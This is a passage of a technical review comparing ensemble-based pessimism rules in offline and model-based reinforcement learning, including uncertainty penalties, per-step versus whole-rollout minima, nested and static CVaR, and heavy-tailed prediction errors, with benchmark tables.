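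Singh tested this assumption on the released RWM-U ensemble. He rescaled the spread separately for each rollout length, fitting the correction on nine recorded episodes and testing it on the tenth. After the correction, the share of errors within one spread matched that of a normal distribution, but the share within two did not. A correction that works for typical errors can therefore fail for large ones, which it must also get right when κ is 2 or 3.

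### Six penalties compared

Lu and colleagues examined how these quantities behave in real ensembles. They took offline systems that, like MOPO, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, and compared six penalties:

- Largest noise: the largest noise estimate from any member, as in MOPO.
- Largest gap: the greatest distance between any two members' average predictions, as in MOReL.
- Ensemble standard deviation: the standard deviation of the members' combined prediction, which includes both their disagreement and the noise they predict.
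- Ensemble variance: the square of that standard deviation.
- Likelihood variance: the variance of the log-probabilities that the members give to a next state drawn from one of them.
- Leave-one-out divergence: the difference between one member's predicted distribution and the combined distribution of the rest, measured by KL divergence.

For the first test, they trained models on one dataset and measured their errors on data that other policies had collected. For the second, they trained policies inside the models with no penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They then replayed the imagined steps in the real simulator to find the true next states. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error, where 1 means that the penalty puts the errors in perfect order:

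| Penalty | Half-cheetah: other data | Half-cheetah: exploiting policies | Hopper: other data | Hopper: exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

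The standard deviation was best or tied for best in every column, but only slightly ahead of the next three. On the half-cheetah, all of the useful penalties did much worse on exploiting policies, where a planner needs them most.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties identify steps with large prediction errors and steps far from the training data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the standard deviation scored 0.90 for the 10% of steps with the largest errors and 0.79 for the 10% farthest from the data. Some predictions were accurate far from the data or wrong close to it.

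Changing the number of members shifted the two penalties based on a maximum, while the standard deviation and variance changed much less. This is expected under the normal model, where the average gap between the highest and lowest draws rises by 32%, from 2.33σ with five members to 3.08σ with ten, while the average standard deviation rises by only 10%. A λ tuned for five members would then be about a third too harsh for ten. Penalties of this kind are still in use. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, bases its measure of uncertainty on the range of the members' predictions.

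More members didn't always make a penalty track the error better. The best number depended on the robot, the data and the penalty, so Lu and colleagues recommend tuning it.

An automated search chose the type of penalty, its weight λ, the number of members (up to 15) and the rollout length (up to 50 steps) for each of 12 datasets. The chosen ensembles had 6 to 13 members. The search picked the standard deviation six times, the variance three times, the largest noise three times and the largest gap never. The variance never performed well on the hopper, but it brought clear gains on the half-cheetah. The variance and the standard deviation rank errors almost identically, so the difference between them is how steeply the penalty grows.

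The search also favoured longer rollouts, often with larger penalties. MOPO had used rollouts of one or five steps, but nine of the 12 chosen settings used at least 12 steps, and the longest used 47. On the hopper with mixed mediocre and expert data, the search kept MOPO's penalty but chose 12 members, 43 steps and a λ of 39. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. Lu and colleagues found that errors within a rollout tend to come in spikes, after which the model can predict accurately again. A penalty large enough to offset these spikes lets the agent use the rest of the rollout.

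Tuning raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2, but it relied on trying policies in the real environment, as did the choice of α in 1R2R. A second experiment used the standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and an automatic rule for adjusting λ, with the same settings for every dataset. Its average score was 49.0, still 43% above MOPO.

Later work partly supports this. Singh's rank correlations are consistent with it, though his ensembles understated the error even one step ahead. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, used longer rollouts, routinely 64 to 512 steps. They dropped the penalty and used disagreement only to decide where to stop a rollout.

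The number of members needed also depends on what the ensemble is for. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its ensemble to make predictions more accurate, not to penalise disagreement. One model did worse than three, but there was no obvious difference between three, five and seven. Three members may give a good average but very little information about the tail.

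### SAC-N and EDAC: hundreds of value networks

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) adjusts pessimism by changing the number of ensemble members. Its method, SAC-N, has no world model. It trains N value networks on a fixed dataset, each predicting an action's future return directly. The lowest of the N predictions sets the training target for all the networks, and the policy learns to choose actions whose lowest prediction is high.

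To explain why this works, An and colleagues treat the predictions as normal draws with mean m and standard deviation σ, and use a known approximation:

expected minimum ≈ m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) × σ,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The multiplier on σ is 1.19 for five networks, 1.56 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.03 for 500. On average, the minimum therefore acts like an LCB whose κ grows very slowly with N.

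The number of networks SAC-N needed varied widely by task. An and colleagues used 10 on the half-cheetah, 20 on most walker datasets and 200 to 500 on the hopper. SAC-N's average score over 18 datasets was 84.5, and CQL's was 73.7.

Going from ten networks to 500 only doubles the multiplier on σ, so needing a very large N suggests that σ is too small. An and colleagues found that the networks' predictions often changed in nearly the same way when the action changed. Training makes the predictions similar on recorded actions. If their slopes also match in some direction, the predictions stay close for some distance that way, and taking the minimum applies almost no penalty to the unfamiliar actions there.

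Their second method, EDAC, adds a term to the training objective that pushes the slopes apart at recorded actions. On average it scored slightly higher than SAC-N, with only 50 networks on the hopper and 10 on the other robots. The scores below are all for 50 networks on the hopper, with different weights on the diversity term:

| Hopper data | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
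| Mediocre policy | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Mediocre and expert | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| Learning history of a mediocre policy | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |

Increasing diversity raised performance from failure to near-expert on the second and third datasets, but it lowered the score on random data, and too much diversity ruined the result on the last dataset. The spread in EDAC depends partly on a weight the designer chose, so it no longer estimates how much plausible models disagree.

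The members also need to disagree much more about actions outside the data than about recorded ones. An and colleagues tried directly increasing the variance of the predictions at recorded actions, using expert data for the walker. At the strongest setting, the spread was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, and the policy's return was 368. With EDAC, the spreads were 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was 5,236.

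SAC-N may need so many networks partly because it trains slowly. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) increased the number of records in each training step from 256 to 10,000 and raised the learning rate. Its method then needed at most 50 networks and no diversity term, and averaged 93.4 on nine datasets, compared with 92.6 for SAC-N. The spread on random actions keeps growing long after the spread on recorded actions has levelled off, and larger batches reach the same ratio between the two sooner. Two ensembles of the same size can therefore differ in pessimism just because one has trained for longer.

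Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared the minimum over value networks with a lower confidence bound (LCB). Raising the number of networks from four to 64 made the minimum perform much worse on seven of 12 robot datasets, while their LCB method, MSG, stayed stable. This fits the normal model, but the training targets may also explain part of the difference. Each MSG network learns from its own targets, whereas the minimum used shared ones, and an LCB with shared targets did worse than MSG even with four networks.

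More networks helped MSG in large mazes, where the data were more varied. In one maze, MSG scored 72.6 with 64 networks and 46.8 with four, using the best settings for each. The larger ensemble subtracted κ = 8 standard deviations from the mean prediction. The lowest of 64 predictions can be at most √63 ≈ 7.94 standard deviations below their mean, so the policy was maximising a score below all of them. A score outside the range of the members' predictions can therefore work well in practice.

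### Keeping a fixed share of the members

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, use a rule for world models that lies between the minimum and the mean. At each step, the rule takes N models from a larger pool and averages the k lowest values they predict, with more weight on the lower ones. They prove, as Guo and colleagues did for the k-th-worst rule, that adding models while keeping k fixed can't raise the expected value.

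They varied N and k on three datasets that mix mediocre and expert behaviour:

| Models drawn (N) | Models kept (k) | Share kept | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
| 6 | 5 | 83% | 118.7 | 113.9 | 110.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 63% | 118.1 | 114.7 | 112.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 42% | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 119.4 | 115.0 | 111.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 116.8 | 113.5 | 109.7 |
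| 10 | 4 | 40% | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |

The best result on every robot came from using five models and discarding none. Using 12 models and keeping five of them lowered the score by 7 to 10 points. The theorem doesn't imply this loss in real performance, because it covers only the agent's own estimate. All three datasets contain expert behaviour, and with poorer data extra caution might reduce performance less, or even improve it.

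The share of models kept seems to matter more than the number kept. Keeping 5 of 8 models and keeping 6 of 10 gave scores within 2.5 points of each other on all three robots. Keeping 5 of 12 and keeping 4 of 10 gave similar scores on the hopper and the walker, but not on the half-cheetah. A designer who enlarges an ensemble can avoid much of the unintended pessimism by raising k in proportion, as CVaR does when α stays fixed.

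## Long horizons: where in the rollout the rule is applied

A longer horizon can make a rule harsher even if nobody changes its constants, much as extra members can. How much harsher depends on where the planner applies the rule. It can apply the rule to the predicted rewards at every step and add up the results, or let each member finish its rollout and apply the rule once to the totals. If rᵢₜ is the reward that member i predicts at step t, the worst-member rule gives two different scores:

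per-step score = Σₜ minᵢ rᵢₜ

whole-rollout score = minᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ

MOPO, RWM-U and 1R2R work per step, while EfficientTDMPC and CARL work on whole returns.

### One plan, two penalties

Suppose five members predict the rewards of a 100-step plan, and each prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five such errors is −1.16 on average, so using the lowest prediction at every step subtracts about 116 from the plan's total reward. Using the lowest of the five members' totals subtracts only about 12 if the errors are independent from step to step, because they mostly cancel within each total, leaving an error with a standard deviation of 10. But if each member repeats its error at every step, perhaps because it has the friction of the floor slightly wrong, the same member is lowest throughout and both methods subtract about 116.

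The table gives the average penalty for each rule:

| Rule | Independent errors: per step | Independent errors: whole rollout | Repeated errors: per step | Repeated errors: whole rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst member | 116 | 12 | 116 | 116 |
| LCB (κ = 1) | 84 | 8.4 | 84 | 84 |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 83 | 8.3 | 83 | 83 |
| Variance penalty (λ = 0.1) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 800 |

With independent errors, the per-step penalty grows in proportion to H under the first three rules, while the whole-rollout penalty grows with √H. Under these rules, the per-step score is never higher than the whole-rollout score, even if the errors are not independent. A constant that works per step can therefore be far too small for whole returns. Here, κ = 1 per step gives the same penalty as κ = 10 on whole returns.

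The variance penalty behaves differently. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances at each step plus a term for how errors at different steps vary together. When errors are independent, that term is zero and the per-step penalty equals the penalty on the total. When errors repeat from step to step, the per-step penalty grows with the horizon H while the true variance grows with H², so over a long horizon it misses nearly all of the variance.

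Real errors usually lie between these extremes. If each member's error lasted ten steps and was then replaced by a fresh one, the worst-member rule would subtract about 37 when applied to the totals and still subtract 116 when applied at each step. The spikes that Lu and colleagues found are closer to the independent case, because their models predicted accurately again afterwards.

The difference matters most when plans vary in length. Suppose a 25-step plan has a mean return of 100, a 100-step plan has a mean return of 150, and errors are independent. If the worst-member rule is applied at each step, the short plan scores 71 and the long plan 34, so the planner chooses the short one. If the rule is applied to whole returns, the scores are 94 and 138, and the planner chooses the long one.

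### One hazard or five

A new plan, E, has five steps, each with a reward of 4 if it succeeds. Each of the five ensemble members predicts that exactly one step will fail and give no reward, and the failing step is different for each member. All five predicted totals are therefore 16. The table compares E with plan C from the earlier example, assuming that C's returns of 16, 16, 16, 16 and 0 are spread evenly over five steps.

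| Rule | C: per step | C: whole rollout | E: per step | E: whole rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst member | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| LCB (κ = 1) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8 | 16 |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 8 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Variance penalty (λ = 0.1) | 11.98 | 8.70 | 14.72 | 16 |

The right score for E depends on why the members disagree. If there is one hazard and the members predict it in different places, the plan will return 16. If there are five hazards and each member has learned about only one of them, the plan will return 0, and only the per-step minimum gives the right answer.

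*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the best argument for per-step minima. Its robot treats the reward function that its designer wrote for certain maps as evidence of what the designer wanted. It then samples reward functions that would have led to similar behaviour on those maps. When a new map contains lava, which the designer never considered, the sampled functions give lava different rewards, and the robot plans against the worst sample.

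In tests, taking the minimum separately at each step was substantially more robust than taking it once for the whole path. A suggested explanation is that a per-step minimum can rely on different samples for different types of terrain, while a whole-path minimum needs a single sample that is right about every type. Suppose there are five hazards, and each of ten samples has an independent 50% chance of recognising each one. The chance that at least one sample recognises all five is 27%, while the chance that every hazard is recognised by at least one sample is 99.5%.

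Even when a sample scores a hazard low, it can score the rest of the path too high, and the hazard then doesn't show in the path's total. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and ten of grass. One sample scores lava at −10 and each grass cell at 1, and another scores every cell at 0. Both samples give the path a total of 0, so the minimum over whole-path totals is 0. Taking the minimum at each step and then summing gives −10.

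This evidence comes from a preliminary comparison that the researchers ran to choose a planning method, and their explanation is a hypothesis. Their samples are also reward functions, which all score the same path. Members of a dynamics ensemble may predict different paths, so by step 50 there may be no common state at which to compare their rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the caution that keeps a robot away from unfamiliar lava will keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

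### Keeping one member or drawing a new one at each step

In a planner that simulates particles, each particle can use either one ensemble member for the whole rollout or a randomly drawn member at every step. PETS has both variants. Their average returns may be similar, but the tails of their return distributions can be very different.

In the five-step version of plan C, particles that keep the same member return 16 in 80% of cases and 0 in 20%. If they switch members at random at each step, each step gives a reward of 3.2 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise. The mean return is still 12.8, but a particle now returns 0 only if it draws member 5 five times in a row, which happens in 0.03% of cases. The standard deviation falls from 6.4 to 2.9, and CVaR at α = 0.2 rises from 0 to 8.6. Over 100 steps with repeated errors, switching cuts the standard deviation of the return by a factor of ten.

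Earlier methods in the style of MBPO draw a new ensemble member at random at each step of a rollout, which treats a fixed but unknown fact as if it were fresh noise. If the members disagree about friction, the simulated friction keeps changing during the rollout, even though the real floor's friction is constant. Ni and colleagues therefore keep one member per rollout, so that each rollout represents one plausible world.

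Choosing the member pessimistically at each step has the opposite effect. The k-th-worst rule of Guo and colleagues can select a model with weak brakes on the straight and another with a slippery surface on the bend, even if no single model predicts both. The penalties then accumulate as in the per-step column above. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant penalty of 1 per step lowers the value by 100.

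### Static and nested CVaR

CVaR also has a version for each place. Static CVaR takes the worst fraction α of total returns. Nested CVaR, also known as iterated CVaR, works backwards from the last step, and at each step averages only the worst fraction α of the values that could come next:

value now = reward now + γ × CVaR_α(value at the next step).

The static version has the simpler meaning, but it can make an agent change its mind for no good reason. Suppose a robot can take a certain reward of 12 or toss a fair coin. Heads gives 100. On tails, it must choose between a certain 10 and a gamble that gives 0 or 30 with equal probability. With α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes is the tails branch, so planning to gamble scores 15 and planning to take the certain 10 scores 10. Since 15 is more than 12, the robot tosses the coin, intending to gamble if it gets tails.

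If tails comes up and the robot replans with the same α, the gamble scores 0, because the 0 is now the worst half of its outcomes, so the robot takes the 10. Its actual behaviour has a static CVaR of 10, which is worse than the 12 it turned down. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. CARL can have this problem because it replans after every action with a fixed α.

The adversary from CVaR's dual form explains the reversal. At α = 0.5, it can multiply probabilities by at most 2 in total along any path. Making tails certain uses the full factor of 2, so the adversary cannot also worsen the gamble's odds. Replanning resets this limit. A planner could avoid the reversal by tracking how much of the factor remains, but the resulting equations are hard to solve, as Pariente and Indelman (2026) note in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*.

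Nested CVaR is consistent because the robot evaluates each future choice with the same rule it will use when it gets there. In the example, it values tails at 10, so it values the coin toss at 10 and takes the sure 12. But the adversary in nested CVaR gets a new budget of 1/α at every step, so it can multiply the probability of an H-step path by up to α^(−H), which is ten billion when α = 0.1 and H = 10.

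For example, if a ten-step plan has an independent 10% chance of losing 1 at each step, its average loss is 1. At α = 0.1, the static CVaR is a loss of 2.85, but the nested CVaR is a loss of 10, as if the robot were certain to lose 1 at every step.

### Planning with nested CVaR, and a milder alternative

Pariente and Indelman built nested CVaR into planners for robots that can't observe their own state exactly and instead keep a belief, a probability distribution over the states they might be in. The uncertainty is about the state rather than the choice of model, but the horizon has a similar effect.

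For two basic algorithms they prove limits on how far the estimated value can be from the nested CVaR that the planner is trying to compute. With H steps remaining, one of these limits contains the factor

Σₖ (H − k)/α^k, for k from 0 to H − 1.

With three steps, the factor is 6 at α = 1 (ordinary averaging) and 123 at α = 0.1. With ten steps, it is 55 at α = 1 and about 1.2 billion at α = 0.1. Sampling N possible futures divides the limit on the planner's error by only roughly √N, so the limit is useless for long, cautious plans. The actual error may be far smaller, since this is a worst-case limit.

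They also adapted two faster tree-search planners and tested them on a pursuit task and a navigation task, with α = 0.1. The new planners lowered the nested CVaR of the cost by 17% to 51% compared with the originals, which minimise average cost. This measure favours the new planners because it is the quantity they optimise. The estimate is also crude, because it used only five sampled next beliefs at each of three steps, and at α = 0.1 the CVaR of five samples is just the worst one.

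In September 2026, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* proposed applying CVaR only to each step's immediate cost. At each step, the planner averages the cost over the worst 10% of the states the robot might be in, then takes an ordinary average over possible futures. The adversary can increase the probability of a dangerous state when the planner computes that step's cost, but the increase doesn't carry over to the next step, so the increases never multiply along a path.

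This limits the error. The part due to sampling possible futures no longer depends on α, and its factor for ten steps is 55. Another part, due to representing the belief with a limited number of particles, contains only one factor of 1/α. Existing planners can use the method by changing only the cost.

The paper compared this approach with average cost and nested CVaR on four tasks, over 500 episodes each. These are the results with one of the two tree-search planners:

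| Measure per episode | Average cost | Nested CVaR | Immediate-cost CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: obstacle hits | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pursuit: steps in a danger zone | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man: ghost collisions | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Pushing an object: collisions | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Pushing an object: episodes that reach the goal | 64% | 71% | 33% |

Both kinds of caution reduced dangerous events, and neither was clearly better with this planner. With the other planner, immediate-cost CVaR led to the fewest dangerous events on all four tasks. In the pushing task, though, where the route to the goal passes near an obstacle, this caution often made the robot take a long detour or give up.

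Averaging did so badly in the pursuit task because it gives a planner no reason to stay out of the danger zone. A step there has a reward of 10 with 90% probability and −90 otherwise, so its average reward is exactly zero.

Immediate-cost CVaR can also miss a risk that builds up over the rollout. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of discovering after its first step that its brakes have failed, in which case each of the next ten steps costs 10. After that discovery, the robot is certain of its current state, so the CVaR of each step's cost equals the ordinary cost. Immediate-cost CVaR then averages over the two futures and gives a total of 10. At α = 0.1, both static and nested CVaR give 100.

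### How a shared pessimistic target can raise the estimate

Many agents learn values from one-step targets, the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, instead of rolling out a plan to the end. With an ensemble of value networks, the agent can again apply the penalty in two places. In the per-step option, all the networks learn from a shared target that already contains the lower confidence bound of the next value. In the whole-rollout option, each network learns from a target that uses its own estimate of the next value, and the agent applies the bound only when it chooses actions.

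Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that shared targets can make the final estimate higher than it would be with no pessimism at all. Their proof uses very wide networks, for which a prediction at one state is a weighted sum of the training targets at others. Let C be the table of these weights, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which describes how a change in one value spreads to the others through repeated updates. Let d be the random differences that remain between the networks. The total penalties are then

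shared targets: B × spread(d)

independent targets: spread(B × d)

The independent penalty can't be negative because a spread can't be negative. But B may contain negative weights, and a negative weight turns the penalty for a positive spread into a bonus.

For example, suppose the networks' remaining differences at two states are independent, with spreads of 1 and 3, and the first state's weights in B are 1 on itself and −0.8 on the second. With shared targets, the penalty at the first state is 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4, which raises its estimated value by 1.4. With independent targets, the penalty is √(1² + 2.4²) = 2.6.

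Negative weights are common when a model extrapolates. If you draw a straight line through two points and then lower the right-hand point, the line rises everywhere to the left of the left-hand point. In the same way, pessimism about one state can raise the value of another.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems with linear value functions and found such a bonus in 221 of them. On standard robot datasets, a shared lower bound with four networks did worse than a single network. In the mazes, where the agent has to combine pieces of different recorded paths, shared targets failed completely with both four and 64 networks, with either the lower bound or the minimum.

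The remedy, MSG, uses independent targets and differs from the shared versions by only two lines of code. It scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest mazes, where the strongest earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Shared targets don't always fail. SAC-N, which uses a shared minimum, did well on the robot datasets, where a shared minimum with four networks matched MSG.

### When the spread falls behind the error

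Disagreement between members can only accumulate over a long rollout if the planner lets each member continue from its own predictions. When every member restarts from the ensemble's average state at each step, the spread at step 100 reflects only their disagreement about a single step. This is one reason why, in Singh's audit of RWM-U, published in November 2026, only 4.6% of true values lay within one spread of the prediction, compared with 33% when each member followed its own predictions.

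The spread underestimates the error by a larger factor as the horizon grows. To cover 68% of the errors, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at the first step, 31 times as large over 100 steps and 42 times as large over 368 steps. A designer who chose κ to suit the first step would therefore subtract only about a fifth of what the 100-step errors require. A per-step penalty like MOPO's needs to cover only the error of a single step from each state the policy visits, but the spread was much too small even for that.

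Another cause is how RWM-U builds its members. They are five small output networks on top of one large recurrent network, the shared trunk, so each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. If the trunk has discarded relevant information, no member can use it to disagree. Singh trained separate full models and found that the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8. The separate models also had more parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw a related problem with value networks, where ensembles that shared a trunk failed in the mazes under most settings, while fully separate networks succeeded.

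The disagreement was still useful for ranking errors. It predicted which errors would be large better than a count of steps did. In a test on shorter stretches, it also did better than the size of the model's predicted movement, a measure that requires no ensemble.

The audit covers one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, with a dataset of ten 20-second episodes. Singh trained no policy, so nobody knows how much the small spread harms a controller. When RWM-U trains policies, each simulated robot follows a single ensemble member, and Singh didn't test that kind of rollout.

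### Long rollouts without a penalty

If disagreement ranks errors well but gets their size wrong, a planner can use it to decide when to stop using the model's predictions instead of how large a penalty to subtract. A cut-off set from the disagreement values themselves depends only on their order, so doubling every value doesn't change where the planner stops.

NEUBAY (Ni et al., December 2025) uses this approach to train a policy from recorded data. It stops a rollout only when the ensemble members disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data, so rollouts often run for hundreds of steps. When it stops a rollout, it uses a learned value to estimate the remaining reward rather than treating the stop as a failure.

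Long rollouts offset some of their errors by giving less weight to the learned value. A training target consists of H predicted rewards plus γ^H times the learned value at the end of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, the value has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.007 after 500. Learned values tend to be too high without pessimism, so giving them less weight reduces the overestimate. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off so that rollouts stopped sooner, the average score on 12 robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the actual returns.

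They then added a penalty on disagreement to the same system, with everything else unchanged. These are the average scores for different weights λ, where the last two rows leave out tasks on which the system scored zero:

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot locomotion, D4RL | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Robot locomotion, NeoRL | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
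| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The penalty did not help on average, and it made results far worse in the mazes. But with the right λ, it produced large gains on some tasks. The hopper score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 with mediocre data and doubled with random data. The best λ differed from task to task.

An example in the same paper shows how pessimism can make an agent miss a better option. The training data cover only one of two slot machines, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large penalty never plays the other machine, even if it pays out every time. Without a penalty, the agent tries it and stays if the results are good. This works because NEUBAY's policy bases each action on what has happened so far, so it can change course. A planner that commits to a fixed sequence of actions can't recover from a bad guess in the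 same way.

NEUBAY is also not the strongest method overall. It had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, but the best competing methods scored higher on every benchmark as a whole, for example by 83.6 to 80.1 on the D4RL robots and 64.9 to 28.8 over all the mazes. It did best when the data were poor or varied, and worst when they covered a narrow range of fairly good behaviour. This roughly fits the theory in favour of pessimism, since a cautious agent loses little by staying close to good data. NEUBAY also uses 100 ensemble members, and with only five its score on the D4RL robots dropped from 80.1 to 65.9. The researchers tuned its settings in the real environment, as was done for several earlier methods.

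Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply a similar cut-off earlier, while the world model is still learning. Training a model on its own multi-step predictions improves its long forecasts, but early in training those predictions are poor and mostly waste computation. Their method therefore stops each training rollout when disagreement among five output networks passes a threshold, which they set from the disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up period. The rollouts lengthen automatically as the model improves.

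On simulated data from a four-legged robot, they compared this with fixed training rollouts of 32 and eight steps:

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Fixed, 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive method needed 72% less rollout computation than the 32-step version and gave the best long forecasts, though short fixed rollouts were more accurate over 32 steps. The gain comes from a better model, which gives a planner fewer errors to exploit. Caution is still needed when training a policy in the finished model. Zymla and colleagues subtract a penalty for disagreement at this stage, and report that the penalty narrows the gap between imagined and simulated performance.

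## Heavy-tailed errors: how one extreme prediction moves each score

Over a long rollout, a small error can become enormous. If an error in a member's predicted state grows by 20% per step, an initial error of 0.01 reaches 91 after 50 steps and about 830,000 after 100. Errors are heavy-tailed when very large ones are far more common than under a normal distribution, and one member's prediction may then lie far from all the others. There are three possible causes:

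- One member diverges. Its rollout runs off into impossible states, so its predicted return means nothing.
- A few steps have very large errors. The model predicts well at most steps, but one bad step changes the whole return.
- The environment's own outcomes are heavy-tailed. Floods and market crashes are rare and extreme, and a correct model predicts them.

Lu and colleagues found both diverging states and isolated bad steps when they replayed imagined rollouts in the real simulator. Some imagined states had values too large for the simulator to process, so they clipped every state to between −10 and 10. The median error over 30,000 rollouts grew smoothly with the number of steps on nearly every dataset, but the median doesn't show the spikes in individual rollouts. In Singh's audit of the walking robot, the errors didn't fit a normal distribution even after rescaling. Neither result shows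 how heavy the tails are, so any particular distribution is an assumption.

### One outlier among five members

Suppose five members predict the same return for a plan, and member 5's prediction then falls by g. The mean falls by 0.2g. Member 5 is now 0.8g below the new mean and the other four are 0.2g above it, so the variance is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04)g²/5 = 0.16g² and the spread is 0.4g. The LCB with κ = 1 therefore falls by 0.6g, and the variance penalty's score falls by 0.2g + 0.16λg². The table gives the change in each score, with λ = 0.1:

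| Rule | Low outlier | High outlier | Low, g = 10 | Low, g = 100 | High, g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2g | +0.2g | −2 | −20 | +20 |
| LCB (κ = 1) | −0.6g | −0.2g | −6 | −60 | −20 |
| Variance penalty | −0.2g − 0.016g² | +0.2g − 0.016g² | −3.6 | −180 | −140 |
| Worst member | −g | 0 | −10 | −100 | 0 |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | −0.5g | 0 | −5 | −50 | 0 |
| Second-worst member | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

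When one member predicts a value 10 below the others, the variance penalty lowers the score less than the LCB or CVaR does, but once that gap, g, exceeds 50, it lowers the score more than the worst-member rule does. With N members, the outlier lowers the CVaR score by g/(αN), so CVaR becomes more sensitive as α shrinks, and its score falls by the full g at α = 1/N.

The exact size of a low outlier often makes no difference, since a plan that scores −60 loses to the same rivals as one that scores −6,000. The size matters when a member diverges on every plan. Suppose member 5 predicts returns of around −1,000, and these vary by 100 from plan to plan through error alone. That adds variation of 20 to the mean, 50 to CVaR, 60 to the LCB, 100 to the worst-member score and about 3,200 to the variance-penalty score. If the other four members' predictions differ by only a few units between plans,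 all five of these rules rank the plans by member 5's errors, while the second-worst rule still uses the other four members.

### What the LCB guarantees without a normal distribution

For a normal distribution, the chance of a return at least two standard deviations below the mean is 2.3%. Without that assumption it can be as high as 20%. The general limit is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

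P(return ≤ mean − k × standard deviation) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

To prove it, we measure each return's distance from a point t standard deviations above the mean. The square of this distance averages 1 + t², in units of the variance. Any return at least k standard deviations below the mean has a squared distance of at least (k + t)², so the probability of such returns is at most (1 + t²)/(k + t)². This limit is smallest at t = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²).

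*Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) shows that a distribution with only two values reaches the limit. Plan C is an example if its five predictions are equally likely outcomes. It then has a 20% chance of returning 0, exactly two spreads below the mean, and an 80% chance of returning 16, half a spread above. To hold the chance of a worse return to 5% for every possible distribution, κ must be 4.36 instead of 1.645.

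Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show how far outcomes can depart from a normal distribution. They used Cantelli's inequality to train simulated agents to keep the total cost of an episode below a limit, with at most a 2% chance of exceeding it. After training, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost for a robot with a limited battery, and 5.0 above it for a robot avoiding hazards. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit would be around one in a billion for the first robot and one in three million for the second. The actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%, about two million and 30,000 times higher. Cantelli's inequality allows up to 2.6% and 3.8% at these distances, so it overstated the risk, but by a far smaller factor. The costs came from the simulator rather than a learned model, so these results are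 evidence of heavy-tailed outcomes, not of heavy-tailed model errors.

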